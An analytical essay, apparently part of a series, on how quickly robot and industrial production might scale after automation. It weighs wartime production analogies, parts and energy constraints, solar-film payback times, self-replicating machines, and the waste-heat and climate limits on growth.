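These trends would change if robots became able to do most manual jobs, because nearly every employer would want them. Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges in demand to estimate how much faster production might then grow. US output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year once it had mobilised, so the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 2.2. For US tanks the multiplier went from 2.57 to 4.47, and for Soviet tanks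 from 1.32 to 1.91.

Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the likely range for this factor. Quadruped production already grows about 2.3-fold a year, and a surge of that size would raise its growth to between 3.2-fold and 5-fold. They estimate that production would then double every five to eight months. For mature products such as arms and drones, they estimate a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

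The range leaves out the two most extreme of the main cases. American synthetic rubber went from no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, although building the industry from almost nothing still took four years. At the other end, growth in world production of the small piloted drones used in Ukraine rose only from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold a year. That seems too low for an industry that went from workshops to over 2 million drones a year, so the figure may reflect flaws in the data.

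Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Growth at wartime rates would raise this to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030. That could be too low, because robots that could replace workers might be worth far more to their makers than tanks were, or too high, because wartime governments could order car plants to switch to military production.

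### Factories and gears

The time needed to build new factories would limit production at first. Denain and Rivière think a new plant could open in six to nine months in China if cost didn't matter, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Western firms could save time by converting car plants instead. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles.

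Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 very large Tesla plants. They base this on Agility Robotics' US plant, which makes at most 500 robots a year and aims to make 10,000. They assume it will reach 60% of that target, which would be at least a twelvefold increase. The plant would then make about as many robots per square foot as car plants make cars, which makes the estimate more believable, but no humanoid factory had reached that level when they wrote.

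Parts are a tighter limit, especially reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Planetary reducers carry the load in joints like the thighs. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids a year at six per robot. Cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, set the same limit, since the world makes 2 million a year and each robot needs four.

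This table shows how many humanoids the current supply of each part could support, using Denain and Rivière's estimates, and how much that supply would have to grow to support 10 million humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year at present supply | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 10-fold |
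| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 8-fold |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 7-fold |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2-fold |

The real ceilings are lower, because other machines need these parts too. Even so, 500,000 is far above present production. If humanoid output kept doubling every seven months, it would take about two years to reach that level from 54,000 a year, and makers of reducers could expand in that time. Denain and Rivière expect them to at least quadruple production by 2030 even without a surge, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible with one. But each robot might need three times as many reducers if other makers copied Tesla's current design, which has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand.

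After accounting for factories and parts, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These estimates are lower than the wartime comparison suggests, mainly because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity.

All these figures assume that ordinary people manage and staff the factories. They also leave out robots helping to build robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to make the build-up faster after the first few waves of production.

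### Magnets and chips

Compact, powerful motors use magnets made with rare earths such as neodymium. The world makes somewhat more than 200,000 tonnes of these magnets a year, about nine-tenths of it in China. If we assume, for illustration, that each humanoid needs 3 kg of them, building half a million humanoids a year would use less than 1% of current world output, and building 10 million would use about 15%. Building a billion a year would need about 15 times current output.

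A shortage could come much earlier outside China. In April 2025 the Chinese government began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets that contain them. Elon Musk said that month that the controls were affecting production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid. China announced much broader controls in October 2025, then suspended those until November 2026 after talks with the US. Chinese robot makers don't need export licences to buy magnets at home, and they account for more than 97% of humanoid shipments, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The controls would slow a build-up in the US or Europe much more than one in China.

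China is weaker in advanced chips because the US restricts what it can buy. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the chips' finest features. Chip production is also harder to expand than reducer production. Denain and Rivière point out that reducers need precision in micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms.

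The number of chips the robots would need is very uncertain. Binder's figures of about 130 workers per $425,000 server and four workers per robot imply that ten million robots would need around 310,000 servers, costing $130 billion. Technology companies already spend more than that on data centres each year. Servers for a billion robots would cost $13 trillion, more than a tenth of the world's yearly output. If the brain comparison behind this estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, even the first ten million robots could run short of chips.

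Cheap chips can cause trouble as well. A shortage of ordinary ones stopped car production lines around the world in 2021.

### A billion robots a year

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gets a far higher number in *How quickly could robots scale up?* by looking at the car industry. He notes that the world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If converted car plants could make half as many kilograms of robots as they do of cars, they would produce about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks reaching that output might take less than five years.

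Without converted plants, he expects the build-up to take much longer. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year would take 17 years if production doubled every year. At 30% annual growth, a rate that many large companies have sustained, it would take 44 years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied that five years sounded about right if people ran the conversion as they did in the Second World War. If superintelligent AI directed everything and governments waived the usual rules, his rough guess was that reaching production of a billion robots a year would take about one year. He found it easier to imagine this going faster than slower. Growing that much from 54,000 a year would mean doubling production every three to four weeks. Nobody has built a car plant that quickly, so nearly all the robots would have to come from factories that already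 exist. Todd agreed that superintelligence might speed things up another fivefold.

Even the five-year version, from 10,000 to a billion, requires tenfold growth every year, which Todd conceded wartime industry didn't quite manage. Getting from 54,000 to a billion would take between six and seven years at the growth rate of US tanks, and more than nine at the rate of US fighter planes.

Todd differs from Denain and Rivière mainly in counting kilograms rather than parts. A billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times present production. Car suppliers also make gears, motors and electronics in huge quantities, so the gap would be smaller than it looks if they could switch to robot parts along with the assembly plants. Todd doesn't show that they could, and he asks readers who know about manufacturing how feasible the conversion is.

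One reader answered that factories usually stop for lack of parts rather than lack of floor space. Carmakers depend on several layers of suppliers, often spread over a whole region, and robot joints have to be more precise than most car parts. This reader expected the scale-up to take 20 years. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expected it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, citing how slowly self-driving taxis have spread even though the technology works.

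The estimates also cover different lengths of time. Denain and Rivière stop three years after the surge, while Todd allows five. If production reached 10 million a year after three years and then kept growing at the wartime rates in Denain and Rivière's scenario (3.5- to 5.5-fold a year), it would reach between 120 and 300 million a year after five years. This is still well short of a billion, but much closer to it than 10 million is.

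Kokotajlo's estimate differs from the other two mainly in how much it assumes superintelligence would speed up the build-up. AI could plausibly redesign robots around the parts that are available, find suppliers quickly and avoid most of the mistakes that delay new production lines. Steps limited by physics, such as hardening gears or curing concrete, would be harder to shorten. Nobody has seen superintelligence run a factory, so a fivefold speed-up is little more than an intuition.

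### Workers coached by AI

Before good robots exist, AI could also speed up the build-up by directing human workers. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to raise physical output tenfold, but their evidence is thin. Part of the gain is a doubling from better workers, which they estimate by extrapolation. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced about 1.2 times the average. At that rate, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, better than about 999 in 1,000, would produce 1.6 times the average. A similar study gives 1.9. They round this up to 2, partly because AI might push people beyond today's best.

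The estimate of a threefold gain from better-run firms is based on papers about how much firms differ. In those papers, a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as a firm at the mean. Davidson and Hadshar give no source for their estimate that moving office workers into manual jobs would double output again. At the low ends of the ranges for workers and firms, those two gains together would raise output 2.7-fold, or 5.4-fold with the doubling from office workers.

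Even 2.7 could be too high, because the studies measure how much workers and firms differ, not how much advice would help. The fastest bricklayer on a site may be stronger or have twenty years of practice, and an AI speaking through an earpiece can't supply either. Former office workers would also need tools and machines.

A shortage of workers may not be the main limit on robot production. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the factories for 10 million humanoids a year, and that 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. AI would probably help more by getting new reducer plants working sooner.

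### From robots to the whole economy

Making many robots is only part of the build-up. In the second part of his series, Binder models the growth of the whole economy, starting from the US economy at the moment machines can first do every job.

He begins with a simple case. Each year, investors put a fraction s of the ordinary economy's output into a separate robot economy, which grows at the von Neumann rate g. If it takes c dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, the robot economy catches up with the ordinary one, and total output has doubled, after

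t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/s) years

Binder calculates that the build-up would take roughly five years with s at 13%, about the share of output that the US now invests in physical capital, and about twelve years with s at 0.1%. Investing 130 times less adds only seven years because the robot economy doubles about once a year, and seven doublings multiply it by 128.

His main model divides the economy into 71 industries. Household consumption stays at today's level, and a planner decides at every moment how much to invest in each industry. No industry can produce more than its existing plant allows. The fastest route is to first build up the industries that make machines, metals and buildings, whatever the planner ultimately wants to produce.

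Machinery output doubles within months, because machine shops are such a small part of the economy that a few months' production of machines and buildings is enough to double their number. Electricity takes much longer. Binder uses the output of utilities, which he considers the best single measure of the economy's overall size. Utilities are already a large industry, and power stations and grids take a lot of capital for each dollar of output. To double utility output, the economy has to build as much utility capacity as it did over several decades, and it can't build at full speed until the machinery and construction industries have grown.

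If plants keep their present hours and new ones open without delay, electricity output takes 4.3 years to double. The next doubling takes 1.9 years and the one after that 1.5. If plants run almost continuously, the three doublings take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. Later doublings are faster because the economy by then has the right proportions for growth and approaches its steady rate.

Delays and consumption lengthen the build-up. In the near-continuous case, if half of output is invested and new plant takes six months to start working, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3. With 30% invested and a one-year delay, the first takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70% hardly speeds this up, because the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand any faster.

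Todd's estimate depends on converting existing plants, but in Binder's model conversion saves a few months at most. The two results are compatible because a car plant might become a robot plant but can't become a power station, and much of the rest of the country's capital is housing or is already used to make things people need.

Binder's model economy has 20 million robots after about four years with near-continuous running. He compares this with Denain and Rivière's range of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year and concludes that his early numbers aren't unreasonable. The comparison is loose because he models only the US, while they estimate production for the whole world. His four years also start at full automation, whereas their three years start when demand surges.

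The model probably overstates how fast industry would grow in the first few years. Real investors don't have a planner's knowledge of what every other industry is about to build, and Binder accepts that they might be slow to redirect their money. He also notes that the economy may already have shifted towards automation and machinery by the time full automation arrives, which would speed up the early years. But the model has only 71 industries, so it treats machinery as one product. A factory that makes conveyor belts counts as capacity for making reducers, so a shortage of reducers could hold up real production without appearing in the results.

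## How short could the doubling time become?

Better technology could bring the doubling time well below the year or so that today's methods would allow. A power supply designed for fast copying might double in a few weeks without breaking any physical law, though nobody has shown that the rest of industry could double as fast. The shortest estimates based on data from real industrial plants are several months. Estimates of days or weeks come from designs that exist only on paper, or from comparisons with living things. All of these estimates cover only the speed of growth, not the size industry could reach before land, ore or heat stopped it.

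### Experience curves

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. An experience curve describes how the cost of making one unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If the cost falls by 20% each time, it halves after about three doublings.

Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves to estimate how much growth would speed up. If robots and other machines became half as costly to make, the same factories could make twice as many, and the growth rate would double. They know of no trustworthy curve for robots, so they use evidence from elsewhere. Halving costs took 1 to 2.5 doublings of production for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy technologies and about 3 for the economy as a whole. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled.

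Suppose the doubling time halved after every three doublings. If the first doubling took a year, each later one would take about 21% less time than the one before, so the fourth would take six months and the tenth a month and a half. If this never stopped, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. The acceleration therefore has to end at some point, but we can't tell from this calculation when.

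Davidson and Hadshar end their projection when robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. At 100 watts each, the power a human body uses, that would run 100 trillion humanoids, about a billion times as many as people had built when Davidson and Hadshar wrote. A billionfold increase is nine tenfold increases. If each tenfold cut in the doubling time takes five tenfold increases in production, the doubling time falls to a few days. If it takes three, the doubling time falls to a few hours, and if it takes only one, to less than a second.

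No factory could double in less than a second, since molten steel takes far longer to cool. An input they consider reasonable therefore gives an impossible answer, which is a good reason to distrust the method even when its answer looks plausible. But they use it only to argue that Earth has room for enough robots for doubling times to reach days or weeks. They also warn that factories and infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots.

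The result depends a lot on what counts as experience. Davidson and Hadshar's table gives 0.2 doublings for computer chips, which they treat as an outlier. One of their readers objected that chip costs halve after about two doublings. Both figures could be right, because the 0.2 comes from a paper that measures experience by cumulative research spending instead of the number of units made.

The weakest step in the argument is from cheaper robots to faster growth. Making robots and computing free would raise Binder's growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.61 a year, so everything else would have to get cheaper too for growth to speed up much. Past falls in cost came partly from employing fewer people, which would save little once robots do the work. Binder found that American industry's von Neumann growth rate more than halved between 1947 and 2017, even as industry gained experience. Engineers in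 an automated economy would try to save machinery instead of labour, and they might do it well, but the old cost curves don't measure how much machinery they could save.

Delays in opening plants further weaken the link between plant cost and doubling time. Suppose an industry could double every month if new plants opened at once, but each one takes six months to open. It would then double every 3.4 months. Halving the cost of the plants would reduce the doubling time only to about 2.6 months, because each plant would still take six months to open.

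### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power system is how long it must run to produce the energy that went into building it, and the system's growth rate can't exceed one divided by that time. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if robots and factories took no energy to build and all the panels' output went into making more panels, the number of panels could grow by at most a tenth per day, which means doubling in about seven days.

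Large solar farms today take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar argued that this sets a minimum doubling time for any solar-powered industry. For the panels people make now, that minimum would be about eight months. Another reader answered that duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in a day or two on sunlight, so nothing in physics requires solar collectors to take a year.

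In the fourth part of his series, Binder calculates how much the energy supply would slow the growth of an automated economy. He assumes that plants run almost continuously and that industry has dropped everything it needs only for human workers. With today's energy mix, the maximum growth rate is then 1.15 a year, a doubling time of about seven months. (This is higher than the 0.88 he got earlier from similar assumptions, apparently because it leaves out construction delays.) If electricity replaces fossil fuels throughout industry and solar farms like today's supply all of it, the maximum rate drops to 0.48 and the doubling time rises to 17 months.

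Switching to present-day solar power cuts the near-continuous growth rate by more than half. This is a much larger reduction than Binder allowed for in the first part of his series, where doubling the capital needed for mining and energy lowered the rate only from 0.79 to 0.70. The estimate that industry could double in about a year therefore depends on burning fossil fuels, or on building solar power with much less energy than it takes now.

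Better energy technology alone could speed up growth by only a limited amount. If energy were free, the maximum growth rate in the economy with today's energy mix would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of five and a half months. Industries such as machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

All these figures come from records of plants that exist, although the robots that run them in the calculation don't.

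### A solar farm that lasts one year

Most of the material in an ordinary solar panel is there to help it survive outdoors for 25 years. An industry that doubles every few months gains little from panels that last that long, so Binder designs a system that lasts one year and uses as little material as possible.

His panel is a thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, and steel staples hold it to the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, perhaps a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that engineers can deposit as very thin coatings, absorb the light. Each layer is half a micrometre thick, which is enough to absorb nearly all the light it can use.

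A square metre of this film takes about 4.1 megajoules to make. In a sunny place it would average 40 watts over day and night, so it would generate the energy used to make it in 28 hours.

The rest of the system has a longer energy payback time. Power has to reach the factories, including at night. Binder uses iron-air batteries, which charge by turning iron ore into metal and discharge by letting the metal rust. For a system with batteries and a 1,000 km power line, the payback time is 10.4 days. Nearly two-thirds of the energy needed to build it goes into electrical equipment, mostly the line's aluminium conductors and steel towers. Over that distance, batteries save energy because a line without them has to carry the midday peak and needs about 2.5 times as much conductor.

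Chemistry sets a lower limit because separating a metal from its ore takes a minimum amount of energy. If every material took only its minimum, the 1,000 km system would need 3.4 days to generate the energy used to make it. But the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that. Most of Binder's improvement therefore comes from using less material, which seems more achievable than making smelting much more efficient.

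### Adding the factories and the delays

The payback time so far leaves out the energy needed to build the smelters and factories that make the system. This energy matters more when industry grows quickly. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, has to run for about 16 days before the energy embodied in its aluminium equals the energy used to build the cell. Over a working life of years, the construction energy adds very little. But if industry grows by 10% a day, the average machine is only ten days old, so the energy used to build it has to be spread over ten days of output.

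Binder makes this calculation for all 36 processes needed to build the system. If g is the growth rate per day, the payback time of the 1,000 km system with batteries becomes 10.4 + 154g days. The maximum growth rate is one divided by the payback time, so

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

which gives g = 0.054, or a doubling time of 13 days. Without the factories it would have been about seven.

He then adds delays, which matter more the faster the economy grows. In his model, making and installing the solar power system takes only a couple of days on average, including the wait for sunrise when a solar field is finished at sunset. Building most of the factories takes two to three weeks.

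| Binder's design | Energy payback | Doubling time with factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| On site, no batteries | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| On site, with batteries | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, no batteries | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, with batteries | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

This table assumes all the factories are next to each other. When Binder adds up to twelve days of transport and waiting at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month. If the factories needed as much capital as today's, the doubling time for the last design would be 32 days with no delays added.

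### How much the design takes for granted

Nobody has built this system, and some of its parts don't work well enough yet. Manufacturers haven't deployed perovskite cells of this kind at scale. The best laboratory cells convert 28% of sunlight, so Binder's 25% for a whole panel is ambitious. The panel also has to survive outdoors for a year behind a very thin moisture barrier. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, while a year is nearly 9,000 hours.

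Binder developed the design with help from Claude, which also worked out how light each factory could be and how long it would take to build. The build times are the boldest assumption, since even Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days. If every factory took that long, Binder's method would still give a doubling time of just over a month for the 1,000 km design with batteries, but nearly forty factories would be under construction for every one in operation. There would be enough energy to build them, which is all the method checks, but the sites would also need cranes, robots and machinery.

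The design also uses all its electricity to build more of itself. If a tenth of the electricity went into expanding the power supply and the rest ran the economy, the same equation would give a doubling time of about 80 days, even without delays. The two-week result therefore means only that energy wouldn't prevent the economy from doubling that fast.

Binder doubts that mining or smelting would slow growth much, but he thinks robots, vehicles and chips might, because they have long supply chains and need advanced manufacturing. In the third part of his series, he says a silicon wafer spends about 90 days in an advanced chip plant. An economy that doubled every 16 days would grow about fiftyfold in that time, so to keep up, chipmakers would have to start about fifty times as many chips as they were finishing. If AI cut the process to 30 days, as Binder assumes it could, they would still have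 to start nearly four times as many. He hasn't done a calculation for chips or robots like the one he did for solar power, and it would be much harder.

### Comparisons with living things

Fruit flies take about a week to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that in good conditions a pair could become about 200 flies in eight days, a doubling time of roughly one day. Rats can double in about six weeks. Some bacteria double within hours, but they prefer the comparison with animals that have brains, because building an industry would require complicated behavior. They conclude that days or weeks are a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots could double.

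One reader asked why this was an upper bound, since evolution hasn't necessarily produced the fastest possible replicator and a superintelligent designer might do better. The objection is right about replicators in general. But flies and rats don't show that an industry could double even as fast as their populations do, because animals don't have to produce steel or computer chips to reproduce. Animals also eat food that other organisms have made, so a fruit fly in a jar of nutrients is much like a factory that receives finished parts.

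Algae are a fairer comparison, because they build themselves from light, air, water and minerals. The fastest-growing species double every couple of hours. Binder points out that algae can't generate electricity, hold up large structures or send energy over long distances, so an economy couldn't run on anything like them.

Another reader suggested growing a large mass of small, fast-breeding creatures, then turning it into big "biorobots" through something like metamorphosis. The biorobots would build ordinary mines and factories. Fly populations can double quickly, and caterpillars rearrange their bodies, but nobody knows how to use either process to make an animal that can do construction work.

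### Making the machines smaller

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) compares how long 126 species and nine artificial systems, some real and some proposed, take to copy themselves. In that comparison, copying time rises with roughly the fourth root of mass, so something 10,000 times lighter takes about a tenth as long. Smaller machines can copy themselves faster because their parts travel shorter distances. A robot arm that is a fifth as long but moves at the same speed needs only a fifth of the time to reach across its workspace.

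One estimate is that self-copying machines a metre or more in size would take months or years to reproduce without nanotechnology. The evidence comes mostly from designs, such as NASA's lunar factory, which would have weighed 100 tonnes and copied itself in a year. One of the machines people have built, a small LEGO robot, copies itself much faster than its size would suggest, but it is very simple and starts from ready-made parts.

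The most detailed recent proposal is *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), by the engineer Carl Feynman. His "Autofac" is a 50 kg metal box about a metre across, containing robot arms and machine tools at a fifth of their normal size. An AI in a data centre controls it. Feynman estimates that a machinist would need about a year to make all the equipment in a normal machine shop. Working at one-fifth scale makes this five times faster. Running without rest makes it another four times faster, but he expects the robot to be clumsy and take twice as long over each job. These figures imply that an Autofac could copy itself in a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

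These five weeks cover only the work done inside the box and wrongly leave out the time needed to make its inputs. Each new Autofac needs steel and a kit of other parts weighing about a kilogram, including all the electronics. A billion machines would need a billion kits, so the number of Autofacs could grow no faster than the ordinary industry that made the kits. Feynman plans for the Autofacs to build steel mills and windmills later, but he hasn't worked out what that would take.

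Several engineers replied that he was underestimating the difficulty. One said the idea was probably feasible with imported electronics but wouldn't be competitive. Another described a company that had spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Its robots could often run unattended for six hours or more, but some needed frequent attention. A third objected that manufacturers use plastics and carbide cutting tools because they work better than steel, so a factory restricted to simpler materials would be less efficient.

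Some equipment also works less well when it is made smaller. Small furnaces lose heat too quickly, and Feynman guesses that a steel mill has to melt at least a cubic metre at a time, enough for about a hundred Autofacs. Electric motors have to be larger in proportion to the rest of a small machine. The power supply would also have to double every five weeks, along with the Autofacs. Thinner solar panels would take less time to generate the energy used to make them, but halving a panel's length and width wouldn't help, because it would collect a quarter of the sunlight and use a quarter of the material.

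### Nanotechnology

Freitas and Merkle recount that in 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman proposed a chain of machine shops, each building a smaller version of itself. Cutting and shaping would eventually become impossible because matter is made of atoms. According to the Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 9)*, parts would need to be accurate to the size of an atom when they had shrunk little more than halfway to the size of molecules. Smaller machines would have to assemble atoms or molecules in exact patterns, which would be a new kind of manufacturing.

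Freitas and Merkle discuss hypothetical nanotechnology that copies itself in about 1,000 seconds. They say a millionfold increase would take two and a half days, but it requires only about twenty doublings, which at that speed would take less than six hours. Their own design for a nanoscale assembler, which nobody has built, would copy itself at least a thousand times more slowly than the trend for living things predicts.

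Some of Davidson and Hadshar's readers thought that superintelligent AI might mostly skip large robots and go straight to nanotechnology, perhaps with one laboratory and a few days of work. These readers didn't show how much experimenting it would take to design tiny machines that make useful machinery. If the experiments needed new equipment at every step, ordinary factories would limit the pace for some time.

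The energy supply would limit nanotechnology as well. Even if making the materials for Binder's plastic film took only the minimum energy that chemistry allows, the film would need nearly nine hours of average sunshine to produce as much energy as went into making it. Machines that doubled every 1,000 seconds could run on stored fuel or existing power for a while, but solar film like his couldn't multiply fast enough to keep them running.

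Binder also expects a nanotechnological economy to need batteries and power lines if it works at night or far from its panels. Batteries can't hold more energy than chemical bonds allow, and long lines need a lot of metal, so he thinks the economy's energy supply would still take weeks to double. If the tiny machines did all their work where the sunlight fell, the thickness of the panels would become the main limit. In that case, he can't rule out the energy supply doubling in several days.

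## How large could the industry grow before energy, heat or materials stop it?

World energy use could double about six times before its waste heat warmed the Earth as strongly as carbon dioxide does now. Solar panels on all the land would allow about eight doublings. At one doubling a year, energy use would reach either limit in less than a decade. Some materials would run short sooner, though most have substitutes. People might also stop the expansion much earlier to protect farmland, forests or the climate.

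Large errors in estimating these limits matter less than one might expect, because industry would reach a limit ten times higher than estimated only 3.3 doublings later. Efficiency gains also raise output slowly. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) finds that the world's output per unit of energy grew by 1.2% a year between 1965 and 2020. At that rate, it takes 58 years to double the output from the same energy.

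### Sunlight and land

The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That is an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts). Binder estimates that his thin solar film would deliver about 6,000 terawatts if it covered all the land on Earth. Today's supply would have to double 8.3 times to reach that level.

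His figure matches 150 million square kilometres of land at 40 watts per square metre, the film's average output in a sunny place. That is too high, because Antarctica gets less sun and some land is needed for farms, cities and the factories that would use the power. But even if only half that power were achievable, industry would reach the limit just one doubling sooner.

Counting doublings from 19 terawatts also makes the limit look slightly closer than it is, because much of today's energy does no useful work. Fossil fuels supplied 86% of the world's primary energy (energy in its raw form, such as coal or crude oil) in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*. Burning them wastes roughly two-thirds of their energy. An all-electric economy could do the same work with perhaps 8 terawatts, which would leave room for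 about one more doubling.

Davidson and Hadshar end their projection at 5% of incoming sunlight, which is 10,000 terawatts, or nine doublings from today. The atmosphere reflects or absorbs about half of incoming sunlight, and Binder's film delivers only a fifth of what reaches it. Getting 10,000 terawatts from the film would therefore mean covering half the planet's surface, including a lot of ocean. Even two-layer panels at their theoretical maximum efficiency of 46% would have to cover about nine-tenths of the land.

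Nuclear power needs much less land, so it could in principle go beyond these figures. The difficulty would then be getting rid of the heat.

### Waste heat

People use energy at a rate of 19 trillion watts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Averaged over the Earth's surface of 510 trillion square metres, that is 0.037 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, get 0.04 from energy figures for 2022. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* gives a higher total of about 23 trillion watts, but the difference is only about a quarter of a doubling.

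*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) estimates that the carbon dioxide people have added to the air since 1750 traps an extra 2.37 watts per square metre. That is 64 times the waste heat, which would have to double six times to match it. Waste heat would have to double 6.6 times to match the effect of all the long-lived greenhouse gases together, which is 3.58 watts per square metre.

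Balbi and Lingam estimate the resulting temperature from the balance between the heat the Earth receives and the heat it radiates. With their inputs, the warming is

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvins, and 238 is the sunlight it absorbs per square metre. Six doublings give 0.7°C of warming and nine give nearly 6°C. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling which suggests that a rapid rise of about 6°C might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide.

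The formula probably underestimates warming, because it leaves out effects such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. In a test case for the US and western Europe, it gave 0.36°C, while a detailed climate simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

This omission matters much more at high temperatures. Balbi and Lingam estimate that the Earth would start losing its water at about 42°C of warming, which their formula reaches after twelve doublings. Abbot and Malani instead use results from climate models, in which 10% to 21% more sunlight sets off a runaway greenhouse, where warming causes more warming until the oceans evaporate. Waste heat would add that much energy after roughly nine to ten and a half doublings. This estimate is better because the climate models include clouds and water vapour.

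None of these researchers expects the danger soon, because they assume ordinary growth. According to Common Dreams' *Other Global Warming* (2009), the climate researcher Mark Flanner said that waste heat would match the greenhouse effect in about 200 years if the use of non-renewable energy kept growing at the same rate. Abbot and Malani get about 300 years to a runaway greenhouse if energy use grows by 2.3% a year. If the population stops growing and efficiency keeps improving, they get 1,500 to 2,000 years, and in some of their scenarios energy use never reaches the limit. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* presents a less optimistic model, in which growth lasts only if people do something about the heat.

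Abbot and Malani argue that economic output can grow without more energy because much of its value isn't physical. Television, for example, lets millions of people watch one basketball game. This is a good reply to the claim that incomes must stop rising, but it applies much less to mines, factories and power plants. If their energy use doubled every year, the 300 years would shrink to about ten.

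### Why the source of the energy matters

Using coal, uranium or fusion fuel adds heat to the Earth's surface by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. Steiglechner, Martin and Feulner (2019) point out in *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions* that even carbon-free sources such as fusion cause this direct warming. Power beamed down from satellites also adds heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would otherwise have missed the Earth.

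A solar panel on the ground uses sunlight that the ground would mostly have turned into heat anyway, so it warms the planet only to the extent that it reflects less light than the surface it covers. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add heat equal to 30% of the power they supplied.

Real panels can do worse, because they turn only part of the extra light they absorb into electricity. Suppose a desert reflects 30% of the sunlight and the panels on it reflect 10%. With 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, the panels absorb an extra 40 watts, as much as Binder's film delivers in electricity. A fusion plant that is 40% efficient would release 100 watts of heat to deliver the same 40 watts. Over dark ground or ocean that also reflects 10%, the panels would add no heat.

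If solar panels covered all the land and absorbed an average of ten percentage points more sunlight than the surface they replaced, they would add nearly 6 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the whole Earth, more than twice the present effect of carbon dioxide. Fusion plants supplying the same 6,000 terawatts of electricity would add 29 watts per square metre, enough to set off a runaway greenhouse effect in some climate models. Ground solar is clearly the better choice for an industry this large, but it would still warm the climate.

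Abbot and Malani note that shading the Earth would only slightly delay the limit, even if it blocked all sunlight. On the figures above, blocking all sunlight would add about three doublings, but it would also kill the plants. Moving power plants and industry into space would avoid the problem, because the waste heat would no longer reach the Earth's surface.

### Burning more fossil fuel

Warming would become a problem much sooner if industry kept using today's fuels. Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is increasing by 0.27°C a decade, according to Forster and colleagues. If emissions doubled every year along with industry, five years of growth would release as much greenhouse gas as 45 years at the present rate. At today's ratio of warming to emissions, that would add about 1.2°C. This figure is rough because some recent warming comes from cleaner air, which reflects less sunlight.

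Slower growth to the same size would cause more warming, because the fuel would burn for longer. If industry doubled every two years, the same five doublings would release twice as much carbon dioxide and add about 2.4°C.

Oil would run short early. The world has used about 1,600 billion barrels, and Binder counts another 1,500 billion as recoverable. He estimates that building today's capital stock took about 500 billion barrels. Quadrupling the economy would mean building three more capital stocks of that size, which would use all the recoverable oil.

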